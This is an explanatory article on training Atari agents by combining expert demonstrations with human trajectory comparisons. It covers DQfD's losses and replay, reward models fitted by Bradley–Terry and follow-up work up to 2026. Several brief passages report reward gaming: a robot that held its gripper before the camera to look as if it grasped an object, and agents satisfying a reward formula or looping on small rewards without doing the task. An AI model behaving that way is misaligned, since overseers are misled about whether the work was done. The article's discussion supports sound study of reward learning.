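# Combining expert demonstrations with trajectory preferences to train Atari agents

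## Background: two ways for a person to show an agent what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, and somebody has to decide how to compute it. In a video game, the points scored usually work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. For these tasks, it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often leads the robot to satisfy the formula without doing the job.

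A person who cannot write a formula for a goal can still convey it to an agent. She can perform the task herself while a computer records what she sees and does, which produces a demonstration. She can also watch the agent make two attempts and judge which is better, which produces a comparison. Researchers had worked with each kind of feedback separately for years before Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI combined them in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score.

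### Reinforcement learning in one game

Seaquest, a game for the Atari 2600 console, will serve as the example. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. An agent plays it through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a learning program operate an emulator of the console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software as a common testbed. The agent sees the screen and has 18 possible actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button pressed. In the set-up of Ibarz and colleagues, it chooses an action once every four frames, or 15 times per second of play. Each choice is one agent step.

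The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in each situation. A good Seaquest policy, for example, puts most of its probability on "up" when the submarine is nearly out of air. The reward at each step is normally the change in score since the previous step. An episode is one playthrough, from the reset to the end of the game.

An episode's score is the sum of its rewards, but agents usually train on a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. Ibarz and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, so a point that arrives 100 steps from now, a little under seven seconds away, is worth about 0.37 of an immediate point. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers grade agents on the undiscounted score, yet agents tend to do better on that score when they train on the discounted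 one.

The last concept is the action value, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). It is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy from then on:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

In Seaquest, heading for the surface earns no immediate points, while firing at a fish may. When little air is left, "up" can still have the higher action value, because a submarine that runs out of air earns nothing afterwards.

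An agent that knows the action values needs no separate policy because it can take the action with the highest value. The usual way to learn these values is Q-learning, which Li (2017) sets out in textbook form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After each step, the algorithm nudges its estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation *s*′. No table could hold a value for every possible Atari screen, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used a neural network to estimate the values from raw pixels. The 2018 agents build on this deep Q-network, or DQN.

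An agent that always takes the action it currently values most will never find out that another was better. The standard remedy, a crude one, is to have the agent take a random action with some small probability. Ibarz and colleagues lowered that probability from 10% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps, roughly two hours of play, and held it there for the rest of a run of 50 million steps, which would take more than five weeks at the console's normal speed. In Seaquest this is enough for the agent to find points by chance, because there is nearly always something to shoot. Points are much harder to find this way in other games, which is why demonstrations are used at all.

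### Why Atari

Machado and colleagues give three reasons why Atari games are popular tests: the games are varied, people find them challenging, and the companies that made them had no stake in any algorithm's success. For research on learned rewards, it matters more that every game has a true reward, the score, which experimenters can hide from the agent and then use to grade it. A table-cleaning agent could be graded only by another human opinion.

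Hiding the reward takes some care, because the score is on the screen and a network that takes pixels as input could learn to read it. Ibarz and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle and withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. Christiano and colleagues had found that such signals reveal information about the task even when the reward is hidden.

A program with access to the hidden score can also stand in for the human judge by choosing whichever clip earned more points. This synthetic oracle answers instantly and for free, and Ibarz and colleagues used it in most of their experiments. It gives the agent some information about the score, but only indirectly and in small amounts. No run used more than 6,800 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, so the comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps.

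A high score is also not quite the same as playing well. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can keep collecting small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would call the aim of the game. So when a human annotator replaces the oracle, an agent may do just what the annotator wanted and still score poorly.

### What demonstrations and comparisons ask of a person

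Demonstrating is the harder of the two. The demonstrator has to understand the task and be able to do it, which in Atari means being good at the game. Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of an expert game tester. On a robot arm with many joints, skill at the task may not be enough, because the remote controls can be noisy and have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, as Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Christiano and colleagues also mention robots shaped so unlike a human that a person has no natural way to demonstrate the task.

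In return, demonstrations give the agent a lot of information. One choice among 18 actions conveys at most about 4.2 bits, and an expert makes 15 choices a second, or at most some 225,000 bits an hour. Most of this is redundant, since the joystick tends to stay where it was and there is often only one sensible move. But even if only 1% were new to the agent, that would be over 2,000 bits an hour. Demonstrations also show the agent places it would not have found. The five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game notorious for its scarce rewards, total about 20 minutes of play and average 33,220 points.

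Imitation learning trains a policy to choose the actions that the expert chose, without any reward, so even a perfect imitator only matches the expert. Ibarz and colleagues call it impossible to exceed human performance significantly in this way. In their Pong recordings, the expert's average score was −8, so a flawless copy would on average finish behind the game's built-in opponent. People also do not always want an agent to behave as they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

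To compare two attempts at a task, a person only needs to recognise which is better. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still say which of two attempts looks more like one. The person does need some understanding of the task. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging any clips, because short clips often do not show what a game is about. The person also needs to see the behaviour clearly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

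The agent learns by maximising a reward rather than by copying a person, so the judge's skill at the game does not limit how well it can play. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that agents trained on human comparisons eventually played the driving game Enduro at a superhuman level. The agent is still limited by the judge's ability to recognise better play, but in most games this is a much looser constraint.

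The drawback of comparisons is that they provide little information. Bıyık and colleagues note that a comparison between two options yields at most one bit. At the rate of 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, an hour of judging yields at most about 750 bits, while an hour of demonstration plausibly yields thousands.

Counting bits somewhat overstates the value of demonstrations. A demonstration shows what the expert does, and the agent has to guess what she was trying to do and how well she did it. A comparison gives direct information about the goal and about the agent's own behaviour, including mistakes that no expert would make and that are therefore missing from recordings. Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations.

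### Learning from comparisons alone

The immediate predecessor of the 2018 work is the method of Christiano and colleagues, which used only comparisons. It trains two neural networks: a policy, and a reward model that predicts a reward for what the agent sees and does. While the agent plays and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward, the system sends pairs of one- to two-second clips of its play to a person, who marks one as better, calls a tie, or declines to judge. At the same time, the reward model trains on the answers so that its predicted rewards, summed over each clip, fit the person's choices. The agent starts by acting at random, so the first comparisons are between clips of random behaviour. The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with up to 5,500 human comparisons per game, covering less than 1% of the agent's experience. Contractors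 took three to five seconds per answer. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing text summaries instead of clips.

The seven Atari games were the ones on which DQN had first appeared, and in nearly all of them an agent pressing buttons at random soon scores points. Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because exploration in them is hard. The 2017 method has a circular problem in such games. Its clips come from the agent's own play, so the annotator can only judge situations the agent has already reached. The reward model then learns only about those situations, and the agent that trains on it has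 little reason to go anywhere new.

This circular problem is most severe in Montezuma's Revenge. The character earns no points until it reaches the first key, and to get there it has to get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull. At 15 choices a second, there are 18¹⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences of inputs for a single second of play. Many of them have the same effect on the screen, but random play still has almost no chance of producing the several seconds of correct inputs needed. Bellemare and colleagues identified the game as beyond their methods as early as 2012, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists it among the Atari games that proved difficult, because long stretches give no reward. An agent stuck in the first room produces clips with no points in them, so the synthetic oracle can only label pairs of these clips as ties.

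In principle, a human annotator could prefer whichever clip moves the character towards the key, and so reward progress that the score does not. This could reasonably be expected to give people an advantage over the oracle in these games, but in the 2018 experiments it did not.

Human play is a more direct way to show an agent what to do, and other researchers had used it before Ibarz and colleagues. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started their agents from positions saved during human games of Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and reported a substantial improvement over earlier methods.

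The other problem that Ibarz and colleagues set out to solve is that comparisons provide information slowly, at a rate they put at a few hundred bits per hour per person. At 750 comparisons an hour, the 6,800 in their longest schedule would take one person about nine hours. The reward model has to learn everything from these answers, including what a submarine or a skull looks like. Leike and colleagues had already written in 2017 that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips would be too many for real-world use. The shortage of varied situations makes this worse, because a comparison that ends in a tie between two uneventful clips takes the annotator as long as an informative one.

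In the method of Ibarz and colleagues, the agent first learns to imitate the expert's recorded play. It does this through the pretraining stage of deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which pushes the value of the expert's action above the values of the other actions. Because the agent then plays somewhat like the expert, clips of its play already show parts of the game that random play would miss. An annotator compares pairs of these clips, and the researchers train a reward model on the annotator's choices. In some runs they also added comparisons that the annotator didn't have to make, by automatically labeling clips of the expert as better than clips of the novice agent. The agent then improves by reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, keeping the expert's recordings in its training data throughout, while the annotator continues to compare clips of its latest play.

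## Pretraining the agent on expert play

Many real systems, such as data centres, have records of how a person or program ran them but no accurate simulator in which an agent could practise. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn from such records, perform acceptably from its first action and then keep improving. Ibarz and colleagues adapted the resulting algorithm, DQfD, a year later. Hester and colleagues gave their agents the game score as a reward, so their experiments measure what demonstrations contribute when the reward is known.

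Like DQN, DQfD trains a single network to estimate action values and has no separate policy. To imitate the expert, the network therefore has to give the expert's action the highest value, but its values also have to predict future reward. Most of the algorithm's design follows from these two requirements.

### A memory that keeps the expert's play

DQN stores each step of play in a replay buffer as a transition, which records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The network trains on small batches drawn from the buffer at random, because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical and training on them in order would repeat almost the same example many times.

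DQfD first puts the expert's transitions into the replay buffer. During pretraining, the agent doesn't play, and the network trains only on these transitions. Once the agent starts to play, DQfD adds the agent's own transitions to the buffer. When the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the agent's oldest one, while the expert's transitions are kept permanently.

The agent's own transitions soon far outnumber the expert's in the replay buffer. In the set-up of Ibarz and colleagues, the buffer holds up to a million of the agent's transitions, plus 17,949 from expert recordings of Montezuma's Revenge. If the algorithm drew transitions uniformly in batches of 32, an expert transition would appear in roughly every second batch.

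DQfD uses prioritised replay instead, which draws transition *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σₖ *p*ₖ^α, where *p*ᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

Here δᵢ is the gap between the network's value estimate and its training target, measured the last time the transition was sampled. Transitions that the network predicts badly are sampled more often. The exponent α controls how strong this effect is, and Hester and colleagues set it to 0.4. The constant ε gives every transition some chance of being sampled. They set it to 0.001 for the agent's transitions and 1.0 for the expert's, and this difference is the expert's bonus.

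If an agent transition and an expert transition both have an error of 0.1, their priorities are 0.101 and 1.1. After the exponent is applied, the expert transition is about 2.6 times as likely to be sampled. If both errors are zero, it is about 16 times as likely. The bonus therefore matters most for expert transitions that the network already predicts well, which would otherwise rarely be sampled.

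The ratio of expert to agent data adjusts as the errors change, so nobody has to choose a fixed one. In most games it settled at a nearly constant level. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two of the hardest games to explore, the share of expert data grew during training. Hester and colleagues explain that the recordings become more useful as the agent reaches new screens.

Drawing some transitions more often than others biases Q-learning's estimates of averages. To compensate, the algorithm multiplies each update by a weight that is smaller for transitions that are more likely to be drawn. The correction is partial at first and becomes complete by the end of training.

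### The four losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from what they should be, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. DQfD adds up four losses:

*J*(*Q*) = *J*_DQ(*Q*) + λ₁ *J*ₙ(*Q*) + λ₂ *J*_E(*Q*) + λ₃ *J*_L2(*Q*)

Hester and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and λ₃ to 0.00001.

The **one-step loss** is the ordinary Q-learning update written as a squared error:

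*J*_DQ(*Q*) = (*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*\*; θ′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ))², where *a*\* is the action with the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*; θ)

θ stands for the network's current parameters and θ′ for an older copy, which the algorithm refreshes every 10,000 steps so that the target doesn't shift with every update. The current network chooses the best next action, and the older copy supplies its value. When one network does both jobs, it tends to pick whichever action it happens to overestimate, and the values drift upwards. This variant, double Q-learning, reduces the drift.

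The **n-step loss** has the same form, but its target includes the next ten recorded rewards:

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + … + γ⁹*r*ₜ₊₉ + γ¹⁰ maxₐ *Q*(*s*ₜ₊₁₀, *a*)

In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) define the n-step loss as the squared difference between the n-step target and the current Q-value estimate. Under the one-step loss, information about a reward moves back through a recording one step at a time. A ten-step target moves it back two-thirds of a second of play at once, which helps when there are only a few minutes of recordings to learn from.

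The **large-margin loss** does the imitating. Hester and colleagues took it from earlier work by Piot, Geist and Pietquin:

*J*_E(*Q*) = maxₐ [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *l*(*a*_E, *a*)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*_E)

*a*_E is the action the expert took, and *l* is the margin, which is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose there are three actions, with a value of 1.0 for the expert's and 0.9 and 0.2 for the others. Adding the margins gives 1.0, 1.7 and 1.0. The loss is the largest sum minus the expert's value, 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7. It is positive even though the expert's action already has the highest value, because its lead over the runner-up is only 0.1. Training raises the expert's value and lowers the runner-up's until the lead is 0.8 and the loss is zero, for instance at 1.35 and 0.55. The third action doesn't affect the loss here because its value is already 0.8 below the expert's.

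The **L2 loss** is proportional to the sum of the squares of the network's parameters. It discourages extreme parameter values and so makes it harder for the network to memorise a small set of recordings.

All four losses apply to the expert's transitions, during and after pretraining. Every loss except the large-margin one applies to the agent's own transitions, because these have no expert action to compare with.

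### Why the agent needs both imitation and Q-learning

An agent could in principle learn from recordings by Q-learning alone, without any imitation, because the recordings include rewards. But an expert tries only one action in each situation. In Seaquest, a recording shows her heading for the surface when the submarine is nearly out of air, but not what would have happened if she had taken any of the other 17 actions. The network still outputs values for those actions, and these values are more or less arbitrary.

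Suppose that "up" has a sensible value of 1.0 and the network gives "fire left" an arbitrary value of 3.0. The one-step target uses the highest value available, so before adding any reward, the target for the preceding step is 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, and the target for the step before that is 2.94. The error spreads backwards through the whole recording. An agent that was playing would soon fire left, run out of air and lower its estimate, but more training on the recording cannot correct the mistake. Hester and colleagues call such values ungrounded.

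The large-margin loss pushes the value of every other action at least 0.8 below that of the expert's action. The highest value in the next situation then belongs to the action the expert took, and the recorded rewards determine what that action is worth. The loss also pushes down actions that would have been just as good as the expert's. It does so throughout training, which can hold the agent back when the expert plays badly, as Ibarz and colleagues found in Enduro.

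Pretraining on imitation alone fails for a different reason. The large-margin loss depends only on the differences between action values in the same situation, so adding 100 to all 18 values on one screen and subtracting 100 from all of them on the next leaves it unchanged. A network trained this way may copy the expert well, but its values don't indicate how much reward to expect. When reinforcement learning starts, the one-step loss compares the values of neighbouring situations, and the errors are huge everywhere. The resulting updates can wipe out the imitation before the agent has learned anything from its own play. Pretraining with the Q-learning losses as well gives the network values that are already roughly consistent from one step to the next.

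### Results when the agent receives the score

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 randomly selected Atari games. A human played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game, or roughly 6 to 84 minutes of play. They averaged each result over four runs and compared DQfD with two other agents. One only imitated the recordings, and the other was a strong version of DQN that had the same prioritised replay, double Q-learning and n-step returns but no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues later used the same recordings.

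DQN agents usually train with rewards clipped to at most 1, so in Private Eye, an event worth 25,000 points counts the same as one worth 10. Hester and colleagues instead used the logarithm of one plus the reward, which turns these into about 10.1 and 2.4. All three agents trained on this reward, so it gave DQfD no special advantage.

DQfD's biggest gain was in learning speed. It scored higher than the DQN baseline over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also started with a higher score than the pure imitator in 31 games. Hester and colleagues attribute this to the Q-learning losses helping the network generalise from the recordings.

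The results over the full 200 million steps are more mixed. The paper's supplement lists each agent's mean score over its best three million steps, and by this measure the baseline finished ahead of DQfD in 22 of the 42 games. DQfD's lead was large in a handful of games where random exploration rarely finds points. The scores for the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues used show both patterns:

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation only | DQN baseline | DQfD |
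|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 19,844 | 366 | 5,401 | 5,173 |
| Breakout | 79 | 3.5 | 275 | 308 |
| Enduro | 803 | 135 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Pong | 0 | −20.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 5,134 | 20,694 | 21,793 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 196 | 1,863 | 12,362 |

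In Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline scored almost nothing. DQfD scored 4,638, eight times as much as the pure imitator but only about an eighth of the best demonstration's score. In Private Eye, nearly all of the benefit came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added nothing. Across the 42 games, the pure imitator never matched the human player, and DQfD beat the imitator in all but three.

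DQfD scored higher than the best demonstration in 14 games, which Hester and colleagues present as evidence that the agent can surpass its teacher. The scores in the supplement weaken this evidence. In 11 of the 14 games, the baseline also beat the best demonstration without seeing any, because the human player was not especially good at those games. Hero is the most convincing case because the player was strong, and DQfD beat her best score while the baseline reached less than a quarter of it.

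Hester and colleagues tested which losses mattered by removing the large-margin loss and the n-step loss one at a time on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. Without the large-margin loss, the agent started at a much lower score and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about ungrounded values. Removing the n-step loss lowered the initial score nearly as much. They did not report a run without the L2 loss.

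On the same two games, they compared DQfD with three other ways of giving demonstrations to a DQN agent:

- Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start, but does no pretraining and lets the agent's own play overwrite them.
- Human Experience Replay, which Hosu and Rebedea had tried alongside their method of starting from saved positions, keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch, but has no pretraining and no imitation loss.
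- Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories has an imitation loss, but a different one. It uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, in place of the large margin.

Hester and colleagues gave all three alternatives prioritised replay and n-step returns to make the comparison fair. DQfD did best in both games, by a wider margin in Montezuma's Revenge. The method with the cross-entropy loss did much better than the two without an imitation loss, so having an imitation loss seems to matter more than which one is used. The comparison covers only two games, where DQfD was already known to do well, so it doesn't establish how the methods would rank across all 42.

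Recording whole games also wastes an expert's effort, since in many situations any sensible action will do. Chen and colleagues had the agent ask the expert for an action only when its value estimates were unusually uncertain compared with those of recent steps. They measured uncertainty either by the disagreement between several value estimates or by the variance from adding noise to the network's parameters. In four tasks, the agent learned faster than agents that received the same amount of demonstration without choosing it. Unlike DQfD, this method requires the expert to be available during training.

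### The version that Ibarz and colleagues used

Because their reward model kept changing, Ibarz and colleagues recomputed the reward of every transition each time it came up in a batch. They also changed several settings:

| Setting | Hester and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the n-step return | 10 | 3 |
| Margin in the large-margin loss | 0.8 | 1 |
| Priority bonus for expert transitions | 1 | 3 |
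| Priority exponent α | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining batches | 750,000 | 80,000 |

They describe their parameters as standard and don't explain the individual choices, but the direction of their effects is fairly clear. With a margin of 1, the three action values in the earlier example would give a loss of 0.9 rather than 0.7. This margin, the lead required for the expert's action, was 20 times the standard deviation of the predicted rewards, which was 0.05. The larger bonus and exponent cause expert transitions to be sampled more often. If the constant for the agent's transitions stayed at 0.001, an expert transition with an error of 0.1 would be about 5.5 times as likely to be sampled as an agent transition with the same error, compared with 2.6 times before.

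The pretraining was much shorter, at 80,000 batches, with 20,000 before the reward model was first trained and 60,000 after. At 32 transitions per batch, that is still enough to go through the Montezuma's Revenge recordings more than 140 times. But the network also trains on a batch every four steps of play, so 50 million steps add another 12.5 million batches. The expert's influence on the finished agent therefore depends heavily on the expert transitions that stay in the buffer and the large-margin loss applied to them.

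Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident how fragile this influence can be. At one point, the black rectangle over the score was slightly misaligned between the recordings and the screens the agent saw while playing, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. They tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and stronger regularisation, but every attempt made performance significantly worse.

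A likely explanation is that the mismatch was the same in every frame, so the network could treat recorded screens and played screens as two different kinds of input. The large-margin loss applies only to recorded screens, so an agent could satisfy it perfectly and still rank actions arbitrarily during play. Reinforcement learning would correct this in games with frequent points, but Montezuma's Revenge gives hardly any points until the agent plays somewhat like the expert.

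The incident matters beyond Atari because few demonstrations match the agent's view exactly. A robot's camera may have moved since the recording, for example. Hester and colleagues note that even in Atari, the human player may use information missing from the agent's input of four small greyscale frames. They give this as one possible reason why imitation learning could not reproduce all of the expert's choices, even on the recordings used for training.

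### Starting from demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on this problem is about robot arms, which move continuously. A network can't output a separate value for each of infinitely many movements, so these agents usually have a policy network that proposes a movement and a value network that scores it. The policy network can then learn to imitate directly, without a large-margin loss. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes pretraining a policy on demonstrations and then improving it by reinforcement learning as standard practice in robotics and language modelling. It proposes a way to keep the pretrained policy from copying the recordings too narrowly, so that it still covers the range of actions the demonstrator might have taken, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of actions to try.

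Some methods that still compare a fixed set of actions keep the large-margin loss. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one to raise the value of expert actions, and it also treats the agent's own successful attempts as new demonstrations. Other systems add an imitation term to the policy network's loss for a similar purpose. *XQCfD* (2026) lists such a term as a common way to stop the policy from unlearning what it copied.

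When the policy and value networks are separate, unlike in DQfD, the value network may not need pretraining. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* They took identical pretrained policies on six simulated manipulation tasks and paired each with a value network that was either pretrained on the recordings or randomly initialized. Pretraining the value network gave little or no improvement, and in several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early on, the advantage disappeared as training continued.

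Their explanation is that a value network trained on recordings estimates how well the imitating policy will do, while reinforcement learning needs an estimate of how well a better policy would do. Even when they tested a policy that already succeeded nearly every time, the pretrained network ranked actions differently from the value network that reinforcement learning eventually produced. To address this, they train several policies on the same recordings and use all of them to collect the first data, which gives the value network more varied actions to learn from. On average this improved performance by 26% over simply pretraining the value network.

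*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion. Its method skips pretraining the value network and instead starts a new one with a short warm-up on the recorded data, lasting 0.5% of the total training steps. With one of the base algorithms, this raised the success rate on a simulated puzzle task from under 0.4 to about 0.7, but it mostly made no difference on another set of three tasks.

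These findings are consistent with the DQfD ablations. In DQfD, the value network is also the policy, so skipping its pretraining would also remove the imitation.

Recent papers also differ on whether to keep the recordings. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, kept them but dropped both pretraining and imitation losses, drawing half of each batch from the recordings and half from the agent's own play. They dealt with ungrounded values by using layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the last layer's weights limit the size of any output value. The network can still overestimate an untried action, but not wildly, and the agent is free to try it. Unlike the large-margin loss, the method does not assume that the recorded play is good.

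*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to fine-tune a pretrained agent without keeping the recordings. The main reason to discard them is that continuing to train on a large dataset is slow. On a simulated kitchen task, two existing algorithms dropped to a success rate of nearly zero when they lost access to the recordings, and never recovered. These algorithms had pretrained their value networks to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, and the first new situations that the agent met lowered all the estimates. Keeping the recordings prevented the collapse but slowed later learning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues instead let the frozen pretrained policy play for 5,000 steps and put only this data in the buffer. Their agent then learned faster than agents that kept the recordings.

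Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, identified a separate problem in the policy network. Once the expert recordings are gone, an agent that keeps training to imitate its data imitates its own recent play, and its actions lose their variety. Freezing the pretrained policy and training only the value-driven part of the agent avoided this.

Other methods freeze the policy but keep using the demonstrations. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), the robot executes the frozen policy's movement plus a small learned correction. Learning usually collapsed when the correction took the robot too far from situations in the demonstrations, so the researchers also trained on a mix of demonstrations and new data. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) derives value estimates from the imitating policy. Its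 method performed well with or without demonstrations in the buffer, while a competing method depended strongly on them.

These methods need far less practice than the Atari agents. *EXPO-FT* (2026) reports highly reliable performance on difficult manipulation tasks after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice on a real robot, although a person had to reset the scene between attempts. Training started from a pretrained model with billions of parameters, while the Atari network learns visual features from scratch, so the comparison is loose.

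Most of this work assumes that the agent receives a reward, often a simple signal that the task is complete. BRIDGE, the recent algorithm most similar to the 2018 method, is designed for settings without rewards. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) introduced it in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It first imitates reward-free expert demonstrations, then improves the policy using human preferences, weighting the two sources by how uncertain each is. Macuglia et al. proved an upper bound on the agent's regret, the reward it loses during learning compared with the best possible policy, and this bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or preference learning alone.

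## Learning a reward from comparisons while the agent trains

After pretraining, the agent can copy some of the expert's play but cannot tell whether its own moves are good. DQfD used the game score to judge them, while Ibarz and colleagues use the reward model.

### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model takes the same input as the agent, the screen at the last four steps, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four steps are enough to show which way a fish or a submarine is moving. Four convolutional layers detect visual patterns, a layer of 64 units combines them, and the output is a single number, the predicted reward for that moment. The network is small, but it has at least 64,000 adjustable parameters, and the annotator answered at most 6,800 comparisons.

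Nobody knows the right reward for a given screen, so the researchers cannot train the network on correct outputs. They only know which of two clips the annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests, connects the two. The researchers add up the predicted rewards over the 25 steps of each clip, which gives the totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, and convert these into a probability:

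*P*(annotator prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Suppose one Seaquest clip shows the submarine hitting a fish and has a total of 1.2, while the other shows it drifting and has a total of 0.4. The formula gives a probability of 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69 that the annotator prefers the first clip. Only the difference of 0.8 matters, so totals of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same probability. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The totals aren't discounted. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same formula, note that this amounts to assuming the annotator doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

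The annotator's answer becomes a pair of numbers (μ₁, μ₂), which is (1, 0) if clip 1 is better, (0, 1) if clip 2 is better and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the annotator cannot compare the clips, the researchers discard the pair. They keep all the others in an annotation buffer and train the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over the buffer:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln *P*(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln *P*(clip 2 preferred)]

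If the annotator prefers the clip with the fish, the example adds −ln 0.69 = 0.37 to the loss. If she prefers the other clip, it adds −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and a tie adds their average, 0.77.

An answer covers a whole clip and doesn't indicate which of the 25 moments decided it. Training on the example pushes up the predicted reward of every moment in the winning clip by the same amount. The network learns which moments matter only over many comparisons, because exploding fish appear mostly in winning clips, while empty water appears in both winning and losing clips. Single frames would avoid this ambiguity, but annotators find them hard to judge. In the tests by Christiano and colleagues, longer clips were more useful per clip and less useful per frame. Very short clips also wasted time, because people needed a while to understand the situation.

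Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. In the simulated robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that predicting exact totals is hard. In Atari, where they clipped the rewards so that effectively only the sign mattered, neither method was consistently better.

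The lowest possible loss depends on the game. A tie adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even when the two predicted totals are identical, and many pairs in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are ties. Ibarz and colleagues therefore compared the loss with the minimum that the mix of answers allows. The reward model came fairly close to this minimum in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Beamrider and Breakout. Its loss was 50% to 100% above the minimum in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro.

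The Enduro figure understates how useful the learned reward is. Points in that game accumulate continuously with speed, so the synthetic oracle will prefer one of two nearly identical clips over a one-point difference. The reward model misses these distinctions but learns that crashes are bad, and the agent trained on it plays well.

### Guarding against overfitting

A network of this size could memorise a few thousand answers without learning anything about the game. The risk is greatest at the start, when the reward model trains for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs on only 500 comparisons, unless automatic labels supplement them. Ibarz and colleagues also set aside a fraction 1/*e* of the data, about 37%, for validation, which leaves about 316 of the 500 pairs for training, each used about 2,500 times.

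When the network begins to memorise its training pairs, its loss on them falls well below its loss on the validation pairs, which it hasn't trained on. The algorithm uses this gap to adjust an L2 penalty on the network's parameters. If the validation loss is more than 50% above the training loss, the penalty grows by 0.1% after each batch, and if it is less than 10% above, the penalty shrinks at the same rate. There are 6,250 batches between rounds of comparisons, enough for the penalty to change about 500-fold.

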